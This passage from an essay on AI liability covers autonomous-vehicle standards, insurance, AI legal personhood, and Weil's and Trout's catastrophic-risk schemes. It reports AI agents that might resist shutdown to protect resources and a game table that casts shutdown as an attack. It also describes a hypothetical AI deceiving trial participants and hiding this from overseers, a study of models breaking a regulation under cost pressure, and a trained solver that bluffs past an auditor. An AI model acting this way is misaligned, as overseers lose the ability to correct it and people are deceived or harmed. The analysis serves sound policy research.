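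The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. In 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, summarised by the Department for Transport, some people thought that this standard meant accepting the present number of deaths, and that machines that never get tired or drunk should do better. Others said that a higher standard would raise costs and delay cars that could already save lives. One respondent worried that other road users might find the cars excessively cautious, which is the concern behind the "useful" requirement in RSS.

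A few respondents said that nobody can objectively measure whether a driver is "careful and competent". It is also unclear how closely a machine should resemble such a driver. One suggestion was that cars should respond faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts reportedly treat as reasonable for people. If the rear car in the earlier example took 1.6 seconds to respond, its safe gap would be 88 metres instead of 43. A car that responds faster could keep the same distance as a careful person and be safer, or drive closer and be about as safe.

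Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected this because Britain has too little data on self-driving cars, a benchmark would be hard to choose, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Instead, it proposed ten principles based on behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and driving predictably. Industry groups generally welcomed the draft. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called it a sensible foundation, and techUK supported the approach but asked for more guidance on how to apply it.

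Two of the principles go well beyond avoiding fault. Under Principle 6, a vehicle should seek to minimise potential harm when a risk arises, whoever created the risk. Under Principle 7, it should be considerate around people such as children and disabled pedestrians. Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that their law firm wanted both to be stronger. The firm proposed that vehicles take active steps to minimise risk, not just seek to, and thought "considerate" fell short of what a careful driver owes to vulnerable people. A car that passed a playing child at 30 mph because any collision would be the child's fault might well breach even the draft principles.

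Under Principle 6, vehicles should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. In the call for evidence, 85% of those who answered the question supported a principle of equality and fairness, and many respondents feared that average safety might improve while some people became less safe. Some worried that the cars would fail to recognise wheelchair users or people who move in unusual ways. RSS could make this worse because it relies on limits to how pedestrians are likely to move. If designers set those limits from the movements of typical adults, the people most likely to exceed them will be children and anyone with an unsteady walk, and the car could hit more of them without being at fault.

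## Whether the threat of liability changes what developers and AI agents do

Rules about fault make roads safer only if they change how somebody designs or drives a car. The proposal to assign responsibility instead of specifying values depends on the same kind of response. The hypothetical robot company in the earlier example correctly compared its expected damages with the cost of delay and chose medium speed. Real executives may not know what damages they would owe, or may have insured themselves against them.

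### Drivers and doctors

There is hardly any data on how liability affects AI developers, so the best evidence comes from older activities, such as driving. In the 1970s, some American states began adopting "no-fault" car insurance. Under this system, an injured person claims from her own insurer and can sue the other driver only if her injuries are serious enough, so a careless driver has less to fear from a lawsuit. In a 2003 working paper, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia used data from every state between 1970 and 1998 to compare states that made this change with states that didn't. They estimated that no-fault laws had raised traffic deaths by about 6%. The size of the effect is disputed, and a 2001 study by David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no detectable effect.

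Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes even without liability, because they could die in one. This may explain why even the 6% estimate seems small for a law that removes much of their liability. The engineers who set a delivery robot's speed are in no danger from it, so liability might affect their choices more than it affects drivers' choices.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment but their families could. Soldiers treated at civilian hospitals could sue too. When the military closed some of its hospitals, many patients had to switch to civilian ones, which helped the economists compare how doctors treated similar people with and without the threat of a lawsuit. They found suggestive evidence that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, and these patients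 did no measurably worse.

The threat of lawsuits changed how doctors behaved, but the extra care they gave had no measurable benefit. They may have given it because a doctor who has run every test is easier to defend in court. A developer that fears a negligence suit could behave similarly, for example by making its model refuse every question about medicines. Strict liability gives a developer less reason to take precautions for show, because the developer has to pay for the injuries it causes no matter how careful it looks.

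### Insurers as private regulators

Companies often buy liability insurance instead of paying large damages themselves. A company whose insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Insurers can restore the incentive by charging careful customers less or refusing to cover careless ones. Whether liability makes an insured company safer therefore depends partly on how well its insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones.

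Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this for most AI risks, because they largely failed to do it for computer security. For years, companies did not have to report most cyberattacks and usually kept quiet about them, so insurers had little idea how often attacks happened or what they cost. The data they did have went out of date as attackers changed their methods. An unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

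Insurers also struggled to judge their customers' defences. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which missed technical details such as how a company had set up its encryption. They then based most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might pay no less than before.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to insure, because experts don't agree on which safeguards work and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model wrote the malicious code. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be common enough to produce good statistics. Pavement robots would probably be an exception too, but a general-purpose model would not.

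Trout (2025), who finished the research before joining a start-up that insures AI, is more hopeful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard if companies were taking too little care to begin with. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant also protects her neighbours, but she gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street does benefit, so it has more reason than she does to pay for fire prevention. AI safety research is similar, because competitors can use much of what one developer pays to learn.

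Trout (2026) cites workers' compensation as one success in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. American states made employers pay for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but machinery and working conditions also changed during that period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the decline was due to liability or insurance.

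Trout also thinks cyber insurers have been learning. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. AI models should be easier to assess than early nuclear plants were, because testers can attack a model cheaply to see how it fails. Even though nuclear plants were harder to assess, their insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated one for every 20,000 years.

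Even a crude premium that depends only on how widely a developer deploys its models might do some good, because the developer pays more as it puts more people at risk and so has a reason to deploy less. But it pays the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so the premium gives it no reason to build the safer model. An insurer that can't recognise better precautions won't lower premiums for developers who find them, so those developers don't get the reward that liability was supposed to provide.

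### The exclusions of 2026

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work.

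CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described growing interest in all three standard AI exclusion forms.

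Insurers that have approval to exclude AI don't have to do so, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. The wording also varies. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would leave the robot company without cover for almost everything it does. The standard forms would apply only if generative AI had played a part.

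Losing insurance could make a rich company more careful, because it would have to pay all the damages itself. A small company might carry on uninsured and go bankrupt after its first serious accident, or it might stop using AI. CSIS says that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Giving up AI might prevent some accidents, but it would also stop deliveries that were worth the risk.

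The largest developers carry much of their own risk. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has at most about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. But developers also use contracts to shift some of the risk to their customers. For most kinds of claim, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

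Suppose a pharmacy chain pays $100,000 a year for a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose, and the chain has to pay the patient $2 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the chain could recover at most $100,000 from the developer. The patient never signed the contract, so she could try suing the developer directly. If she sues only the pharmacy chain, it bears most of the loss even though it can't retrain the model.

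### What chatbot companies did after families sued

Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the AI industry oppose shielding developers from liability because they think the threat of it makes developers manage risk. The chatbot lawsuits seem at first to support this view.

Character Technologies announced new protections in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued it. These included a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In November 2025, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it.

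But the companies were under several kinds of pressure. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered both of them to provide information about how their chatbots affect children, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. California's legislature was also passing a law on companion chatbots. In August 2025, after a Reuters report about its internal rules, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, which suggests that bad publicity can be enough to make a company act. Lawsuits also create bad publicity, so it is hard to tell whether a company is responding to the publicity or to the damages it might have to pay.

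Some changes also came before the lawsuits. About three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI began reminding users to take breaks during long conversations. To isolate the effect of a lawsuit, a researcher would want to compare similar companies that had the same regulators and press coverage without facing the same suits, but there are too few large chatbot companies to do that.

### Reasons not to look for danger

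Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from studying risks is easiest to understand under negligence law. A developer generally isn't negligent for failing to prevent harm it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. But if its own researchers warn it in writing about a danger and it releases the model anyway, anyone the model injures can use the warning as strong evidence. A jury might also award punitive damages because of the warning.

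Similarly, Schwarcz and Wolff note that insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee investigations of cyberattacks, and that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. Trout adds that lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This makes the company easier to defend in court, but it learns less about how to prevent another attack.

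Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw if it exists, and fixing it would cost $20 million. Testing, and fixing the flaw if there is one, costs $3 million on average and prevents $5 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to test.

Under negligence, a developer that tests has taken proper care and owes nothing, but it has still spent an average of $3 million. If it doesn't test, its victims will have to convince a court that it should have. If they would win one time in five, the developer's expected damages are only $1 million, and it saves money by not testing. Testing is cheaper only if the victims would win more than 60% of the time.

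Strict liability helps, because the developer then expects to pay $5 million if it doesn't test. But victims still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the test results might help them. If they could prove this only half the time without those results, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million for not testing, which would again be cheaper than testing.

A court can reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. Legislators can also require developers to disclose what they know. California's SB 53 makes large developers report their models' risks and safeguards, and caps the fine at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Schwarcz and Wolff think the state was wise to emphasise reporting over liability because regulators and insurers need the data. Trout also welcomes the law but would add a clearer rule that developers must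 pay for catastrophes even if nobody proves they were negligent.

### Holding the agent itself liable

Some legal scholars doubt that pressure on companies will be enough as AI agents work for longer without supervision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask readers to imagine that the law can punish only Walmart when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. Managers often can't foresee such a crime or watch every employee closely enough to prevent it, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. *How to Count AIs* argues that the people who train and use AI agents will likewise be unable to check every decision the agents make.

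Their argument doesn't require AI agents to be conscious. They point out that agents already pursue goals and change their plans when they meet obstacles. If breaking the law made its goal harder to achieve, a competent agent would take this into account.

Salib and Goldstein had made a broader argument for giving AI systems legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start from a situation in which humans and powerful AIs have conflicting goals, and each side fears that the other will attack. For humans, attacking might mean switching the AIs off or retraining them. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each pair is for humans and the second for the AIs:

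| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. They get 5 instead of 3 if the AIs are peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the AIs attack. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, and either side would lose the gains from future trade by attacking. If those gains raise each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 7, peace is worth more than a surprise attack, which is still worth 5. But attacking remains the best response to an attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Like Hanson's argument, this one depends on humans still having something the AIs would rather buy than take.

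Property would also give courts a way to deter AIs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites Salib and Goldstein's point that an AI without property has nothing to lose, and compares AIs to ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims, without anyone having to believe that the ship is guilty. A court might similarly seize the funds of an AI agent that pays for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

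The paper borrows another idea from Roman law, under which a slave owner could give a slave a fund to trade with and be liable for the slave's business debts only up to the value of the fund. A modern law could require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance before it does business with strangers. That would compensate some victims even if the agent didn't care about losing the money.

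### Sanctions against something that can copy itself

*A Pragmatic View* accepts that an AI agent facing a penalty could try to avoid it by creating a clone with new credentials, much as a dishonest businessman closes an indebted company and opens another under a new name. It suggests requiring agents to register and denying unregistered ones access to payments and leading AI models. A permanent record of which agent created which could make it harder for a clone to hide its parent's history.

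Arbel and colleagues think that deterrence depends on which AIs share a goal, so tracking copies isn't enough. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are both satisfied as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing Anna won't deter them if Betty can carry on, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes or give Betty her money before a court can take it. To deter them, the law has to treat them as one person. If the twins didn't care about each other, it would have to punish the one who did wrong.

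It can be hard to tell which case applies with AI agents. A user's request might start a dozen copies of one model and several of another. These agents could all share a goal or have slightly different ones, and most of them might no longer exist by the time anyone sues.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. An AI would need the company's secure digital certificate to spend its money or sign a contract in its name. Because AIs need money and computing power for almost any long-term goal, the AIs in charge should share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would act like single agents with stable goals and avoid harming people, because paying damages would leave them less to spend.

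The A-corp proposal is an ingenious answer to the problem of identity, but badly run A-corps could hurt people before competition eliminates them. A small A-corp would also be too poor to pay damages for any serious accident. And if two A-corps had the same goal, one could take the risks while the other kept the money.

The A-corp also works only on AIs that want to keep their resources. AI safety researchers have long worried that AIs will seek resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues accept this prediction and think the law can make use of the desire for resources. But an AI that follows the law to protect its assets may also resist being switched off, as DeBardeleben feared.

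### An experiment with twelve models

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment on how AI agents respond when their employer faces a fine. Twelve language models were each given the job of "Penny", a company's purchasing assistant, who had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation covered suppliers' environmental certification, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The uncertified suppliers were also faster and better.

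The researchers wanted to compare three theories of why people obey the law. Deterrence theory predicts that people obey when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking the rule, however the rule is worded. According to legitimacy theory, people obey because they accept the authority behind the rule. According to the third theory, law works largely by showing people what others do and find acceptable.

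The researchers varied the wording and the penalty. Some versions ordered the company to use certified suppliers, some only mentioned that a regulation existed, and others described compliance as optional. The small fine was $2,400, and the prompt described an audit as unlikely. The researchers took "unlikely" to mean about a 20% chance, so the expected fine was $480, far below the $2,400 the company would save by breaking the rule. The large fine was $7,200 and an audit was described as likely, so the expected fine was $5,760.

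These are the percentages of runs in which six of the models chose a certified supplier:

| Model | Order, no fine mentioned | Order, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

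Deterrence theory can't explain why Grok complied less under neutral wording, since the penalties were the same. More strangely, adding the small fine to the order lowered compliance at least slightly in seven of the twelve models, while the other five stayed at 100%. Gemini always obeyed when the prompt mentioned no fine, only 34% of the time with the small fine, and always again with the large one.

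Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. In Cooter's terms, the parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare rather than a sanction.

A simpler explanation fits deterrence theory. If Gemini doesn't know the penalty, it may assume that it could be large. Learning that the fine is small would then make breaking the law more attractive. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found a similar pattern when language models played people tempted to commit crimes. The simulated people offended much more often when the prompt told them that offenders rarely get into trouble, and less often as the expected punishment grew. But those models were imitating people, so this is weaker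 evidence about how an AI agent would act as itself.

Mentioning in the prompt that another company had been fined also had a large effect. With neutral wording and a small fine, it raised the rate at which Grok chose a certified supplier from 8% to 92%, and Gemini's rate from 12% to 80%. The mention may have shown the models what was normal, or made a fine seem more likely.

Pressure from inside the company often reduced compliance. When the board had a policy of cutting costs, five of the models almost never complied, whatever the fine. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time under neutral wording and a small fine. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only Qwen back to 100% compliance.

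Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models, and neither standard benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would do well. The study covers one kind of purchase, with 25 runs for each combination of conditions, and leaves out the strongest models of the time. Because the company, not Penny, would have paid the fine, the results are most relevant to today's law, under which someone other than the agent is liable for what it does.

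Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions for models like Gemini and Gemma. A company that wanted to avoid fines might therefore do best to calculate its own liability and give its agent a firm rule. Liability would then influence the agent only through the company's decision about what the agent should do, which is a form of value specification.

### Penalties in training

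Developers can also penalise a model during training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the solver, to write code and another, the auditor, to look for bugs in it. The solver could decline a problem instead of guessing, and the auditor could challenge an answer or let it pass.

Their theory shows why harsher penalties may not help. Suppose the solver gains 1 point by bluffing and loses 4 if the auditor checks its answer. Bluffing benefits the solver only if the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of answers, and at equilibrium the auditor checks exactly a quarter. With a 10-point penalty, it checks only a tenth, so the harsher penalty may reduce checking rather than bluffing.

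The harsher penalty has reduced checking without making the solver bluff less. The solver's rate of bluffing at the new balance depends on what the auditor gains and loses by checking, because checking is worthwhile only if there are enough bluffs to catch. Regulators could face the same problem if large fines led them to inspect less. Private lawsuits are different because larger damages also give victims more reason to sue.

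The balance is also unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues let another program adjust the rewards as training went on. The solver then answered 29% of test problems wrongly, down from 62%, compared with about 60% when the rewards stayed fixed. On a separate set of coding problems, it answered 57% wrongly, compared with 84% for a model trained with simple fixed rewards. These results come from single training runs of a small model.

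The researchers gave the program a table of values so that it could adjust the rewards according to which outcomes were better. A correct answer was worth 1 point and declining 0.1. A wrong answer was worth 0.5 if the auditor caught it and −1 if the auditor missed it, while a false alarm subtracted 0.3. The solver learned to decline more often, and on the new problems it declined so often that it scored below the untrained model by this table. In a side experiment with no auditor, a reward for declining made the solver decline almost everything. The penalties changed the solver's behaviour, but humans had to decide how much declining was worth compared with giving a risky answer.

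### Whether penalties can replace goals

A penalty deters an agent only if it sets back something the agent wants. Suppose a delivery agent's only goal is to finish tonight's round by midnight. Losing money in court next month would not affect that goal, so the threat gives the agent no reason to slow down for pedestrians. A threat to cut off its power at nine tonight might work, but courts rarely act that fast.

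Damages can influence the agent only if somebody gives it a goal that depends on keeping money over a long period. This is much easier than teaching it to weigh a toddler's safety against a heart patient's need for medicine. If it worked, supporters of liability could fairly say they had made the problem of specifying values much smaller.

But the agent would still need other goals, since a robot that only wanted to keep its money could do so by staying in the warehouse. Those goals would determine how it behaved when it expected to pay nothing, for example because it could hide what it had done or because the result didn't legally count as harm. When it did expect to pay, it would weigh each person's injury by the damages, which a judge, jury or legislator would have set.

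## Whether liability can be made to reach catastrophic risk

If the $20 billion developer in the earlier example did $1 trillion of harm, $980 billion would go unpaid, and liability for that amount therefore gives the developer no reason to be careful. Several scholars have proposed ways to make someone pay for the unpaid harm, or for the risk of it, before a disaster happens.

### Damages for near misses

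Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it lies to people and pressures them into taking part, and it hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Weil would add punitive damages, because whoever released the system couldn't have been confident that it would deceive people only about a drug trial. If the jury finds that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, and each participant receives an additional $20 million in punitive damages.

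Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm that no court could collect, estimated as of the time when the developer trained or released the model.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages.
- CT is the total expected harm for which courts could make the developer pay.
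- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the larger risk.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the harms in CT.

The link, EP, is what economists call an elasticity. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose that the system deceived only 50 of the participants, and the other 50 fell ill because of a typing error in the dosage instructions. Stopping the system from deceiving people would make a catastrophe less likely, but correcting the typing error would not. If EP is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, the average is 0.5. Each deceived participant then receives $40 million in punitive damages, and the others receive none. The developer still pays $2 billion, but it now has a strong reason to prevent deception.

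CT is defined as the expected compensable harm. If a near miss was only 50% likely, CT is half of what the victims actually suffered, so the formula doubles the total award. Doubling is correct because the developer will pay only half the time. Weil's clinical trial example omits this step, and he suggests elsewhere that a court could use the harm the system actually did instead. A developer would then pay, on average, for less than the risk it created.

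With the correction, the $20 billion developer would owe these amounts for each near miss:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Expected unpayable harm | Award if near misses are 50% likely each year | Award if near misses are 5% likely each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $98 million | $196 million | $1.96 billion |
| 0.1% | $980 million | $1.96 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 1% | $9.8 billion | $19.6 billion | $196 billion |

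At a risk of 0.01% and with frequent near misses, the developer can easily pay the $196 million award, and it would be willing to spend a few million dollars a year to make its models safer. At 1%, the award takes almost everything the firm is worth. If the risk were any higher, the developer couldn't pay in full and the extra danger would add nothing to what it pays, so the proposal works worst for the most dangerous developers.

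According to Weil, this limit depends on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm, but if there are only ten, the limit falls to ten times.

### Juries and probabilities

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil suggests that jurors could rely on experts who test models. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate whether the model was capable of it, and another would estimate how likely a capable model would be to do it. Adding up the results would give a minimum for N, since the testers would probably miss some possibilities.

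Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be improvised and to vary widely from court to court. He also thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Hanson's *Foom Liability* would limit juries' discretion with a checklist of danger signs and a fixed formula that increases damages for each sign present. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replies that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have a lot of discretion and the damages would correspond only loosely to the actual risk.

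Weil has two main answers to the worry about guesswork. The first is that regulators also have to guess, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. This is only partly convincing, because his own formula depends on what a reasonable developer would have believed beforehand. The jury may treat the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, but it must not raise the probability merely because something went wrong.

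His other answer is that juries' errors won't matter much if awards are too high as often as they are too low, since developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This works for small awards but not for very large ones. Suppose the correct award is $19.6 billion, and half of juries would award $9.8 billion and the other half $29.4 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can never pay more than $20 billion, so it expects to pay only $14.9 billion.

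### Missing warnings

A developer could also avoid punitive damages by preventing near misses while leaving the larger danger in place. In the table, a developer with a 1% risk of catastrophe expects to pay $9.8 billion a year if near misses are 50% likely. If it trained its models to behave well in every situation where a small failure would come to light, and this made near misses only 5% likely, it would owe $196 billion under the formula after each one. But it has only $20 billion, so its expected payment would fall by $8.8 billion, to $1 billion a year, even though a catastrophe would be no less likely.

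Weil acknowledges this danger. The elasticity terms are meant to reduce it, because a developer that prevents only unimportant accidents still owes full punitive damages when an important one occurs. But he concedes that the terms fail if the developer eliminates the compensable harms altogether.

Some catastrophes might come without any warning, even if nobody suppresses the signs. Weil points out that the rule could work without any lawsuits, as long as developers expect near misses to be likely and make their models safer to avoid paying for them. He doesn't claim to know how likely near misses are. If there were good reason to think near misses are rare, he says, governments might need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

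*The limits of liability* (2024) concedes other limits. A developer might publish research that helps rivals catch up with the leading company, which might respond by rushing out a dangerous model. The victims couldn't realistically sue the developer that published the research. Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability rules, and courts might then struggle to collect damages from them. Government officials care more about politics than paying damages, so liability would have little effect on a nationalized AI project.

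There are also legal obstacles. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil wants them to be available even when the developer was careful. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the $20 million award in Weil's example is 200 times the participant's ordinary damages. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to expand punitive damages themselves and puts more hope in legislators, although he admits that when they rewrite tort law, they nearly always limit liability. He hopes that if the public becomes alarmed enough to consider banning powerful models, making developers pay for their risks will look moderate.

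### Compulsory insurance

Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a talk in which Weil, who now presents punitive damages as part of a package, combined them with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model was likely to do. The developer could release the model only if it bought enough insurance to cover that harm or showed that it had enough capital to do so.

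Requiring insurance helps when a developer's executives don't believe their models are dangerous, because they also have to convince an insurer. It also makes the developer pay before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the law required a developer worth $20 billion to carry $200 billion of insurance, and its models had a 1% yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. An insurer that charged only the expected payout would want $2 billion a year. A precaution that halved the risk would then save the developer $1 billion a year in premiums. Without insurance, the same precaution would save it only $100 million a year in expected damages, because it could lose no more than the $20 billion it is worth.

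The saving depends on the insurer recognising that the precaution works, and insurers' record with cyberattacks gives some reason to doubt they would. Insurers also don't sell policies this large. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, the largest policies cover about $10 billion. He would start by treating harms above a fairly low limit as uninsurable, leaving them to punitive damages, and raise the limit if developers proved they could buy more cover. If a regulator required $200 billion of cover now, most developers probably couldn't release the model.

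Trout proposes a somewhat different scheme in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. He would cap their liability well above what they could pay themselves and require them to insure up to the cap. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly lead them to scale back their work. Weil, by contrast, rejects caps for AI.

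Trout expects insurers to pay for safety research as well as set prices. They would have to pool their money to cover such large losses, so they wouldn't be competing with each other and would all benefit from the research. He also sees promise in mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Members of one nuclear mutual must join the industry's own safety institute, which once got a utility's chief executive fired by showing the utility's board and the government regulator a series of warnings that management had ignored.

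Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on a draft report for California, point out that insurance can't replace liability because an insurer has little to pay if its customer owes nothing. Insurance alone also can't put a price on the risk of human extinction, since no insurer would ever have to pay that claim. An insurer that covered punitive damages for near misses would have some reason to consider that risk.

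This approach leaves the choice of safety measures to developers and insurers, which is an advantage if they know more than officials do. But someone still has to decide how much insurance a model needs. A regulator who requires $100 billion of insurance because a model might kill 10,000 people has valued each life at $10 million.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a compulsory government program for risks that no private insurer can cover. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, based on the expected harm. The fee would be $98 million for a model with a 0.01% chance of causing $980 billion of unpayable harm, and $9.8 billion if the chance were 1%.

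Trout calls this insurance but notes that the fee also works as a tax on risk. For extinction it could only be a tax, because no government would be left to pay anyone. The fee's great advantage over punitive damages is that it doesn't depend on near misses. But it is open to Weil's objection that the risk from a training run is hard to estimate in advance.

Trout would get the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which experts give their own answers and predict how others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. For example, if experts predict that 20% of their colleagues will put the risk of some disaster above 1%, but 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Under certain assumptions, an expert who thinks most of the others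 are honest does best by being honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risk, since they pay the fee. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, surveying mostly independent experts, and fining anyone who colludes.

The survey can reward experts for answering honestly, but they may still not know the risk. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts on the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. The median answer was 5%, and a tenth of them said 25% or more. Experts might disagree even more about the risk from a single model, and the fee would depend on whose answers counted.

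Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. He criticizes the American nuclear program for basing its fees on a plant's maximum output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. His own program would have the same fault unless careful developers paid less than careless ones who used the same amount of computing power.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Under its standard formula, a $4 million gift from one developer attracts no matching money, but $1 million each from four developers attracts another $12 million from the government. The idea is that a project several rivals are willing to pay for is probably useful to all of them.

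Other proposals would still have private insurers cover the first part of the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the government cover only losses beyond what the private sector can bear, and require security measures or premiums in return. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a backstop. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop would encourage recklessness, because developers would expect taxpayers to cover the worst losses.

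### Making rivals pay

If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, Friedman would make the other leading developers cover the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

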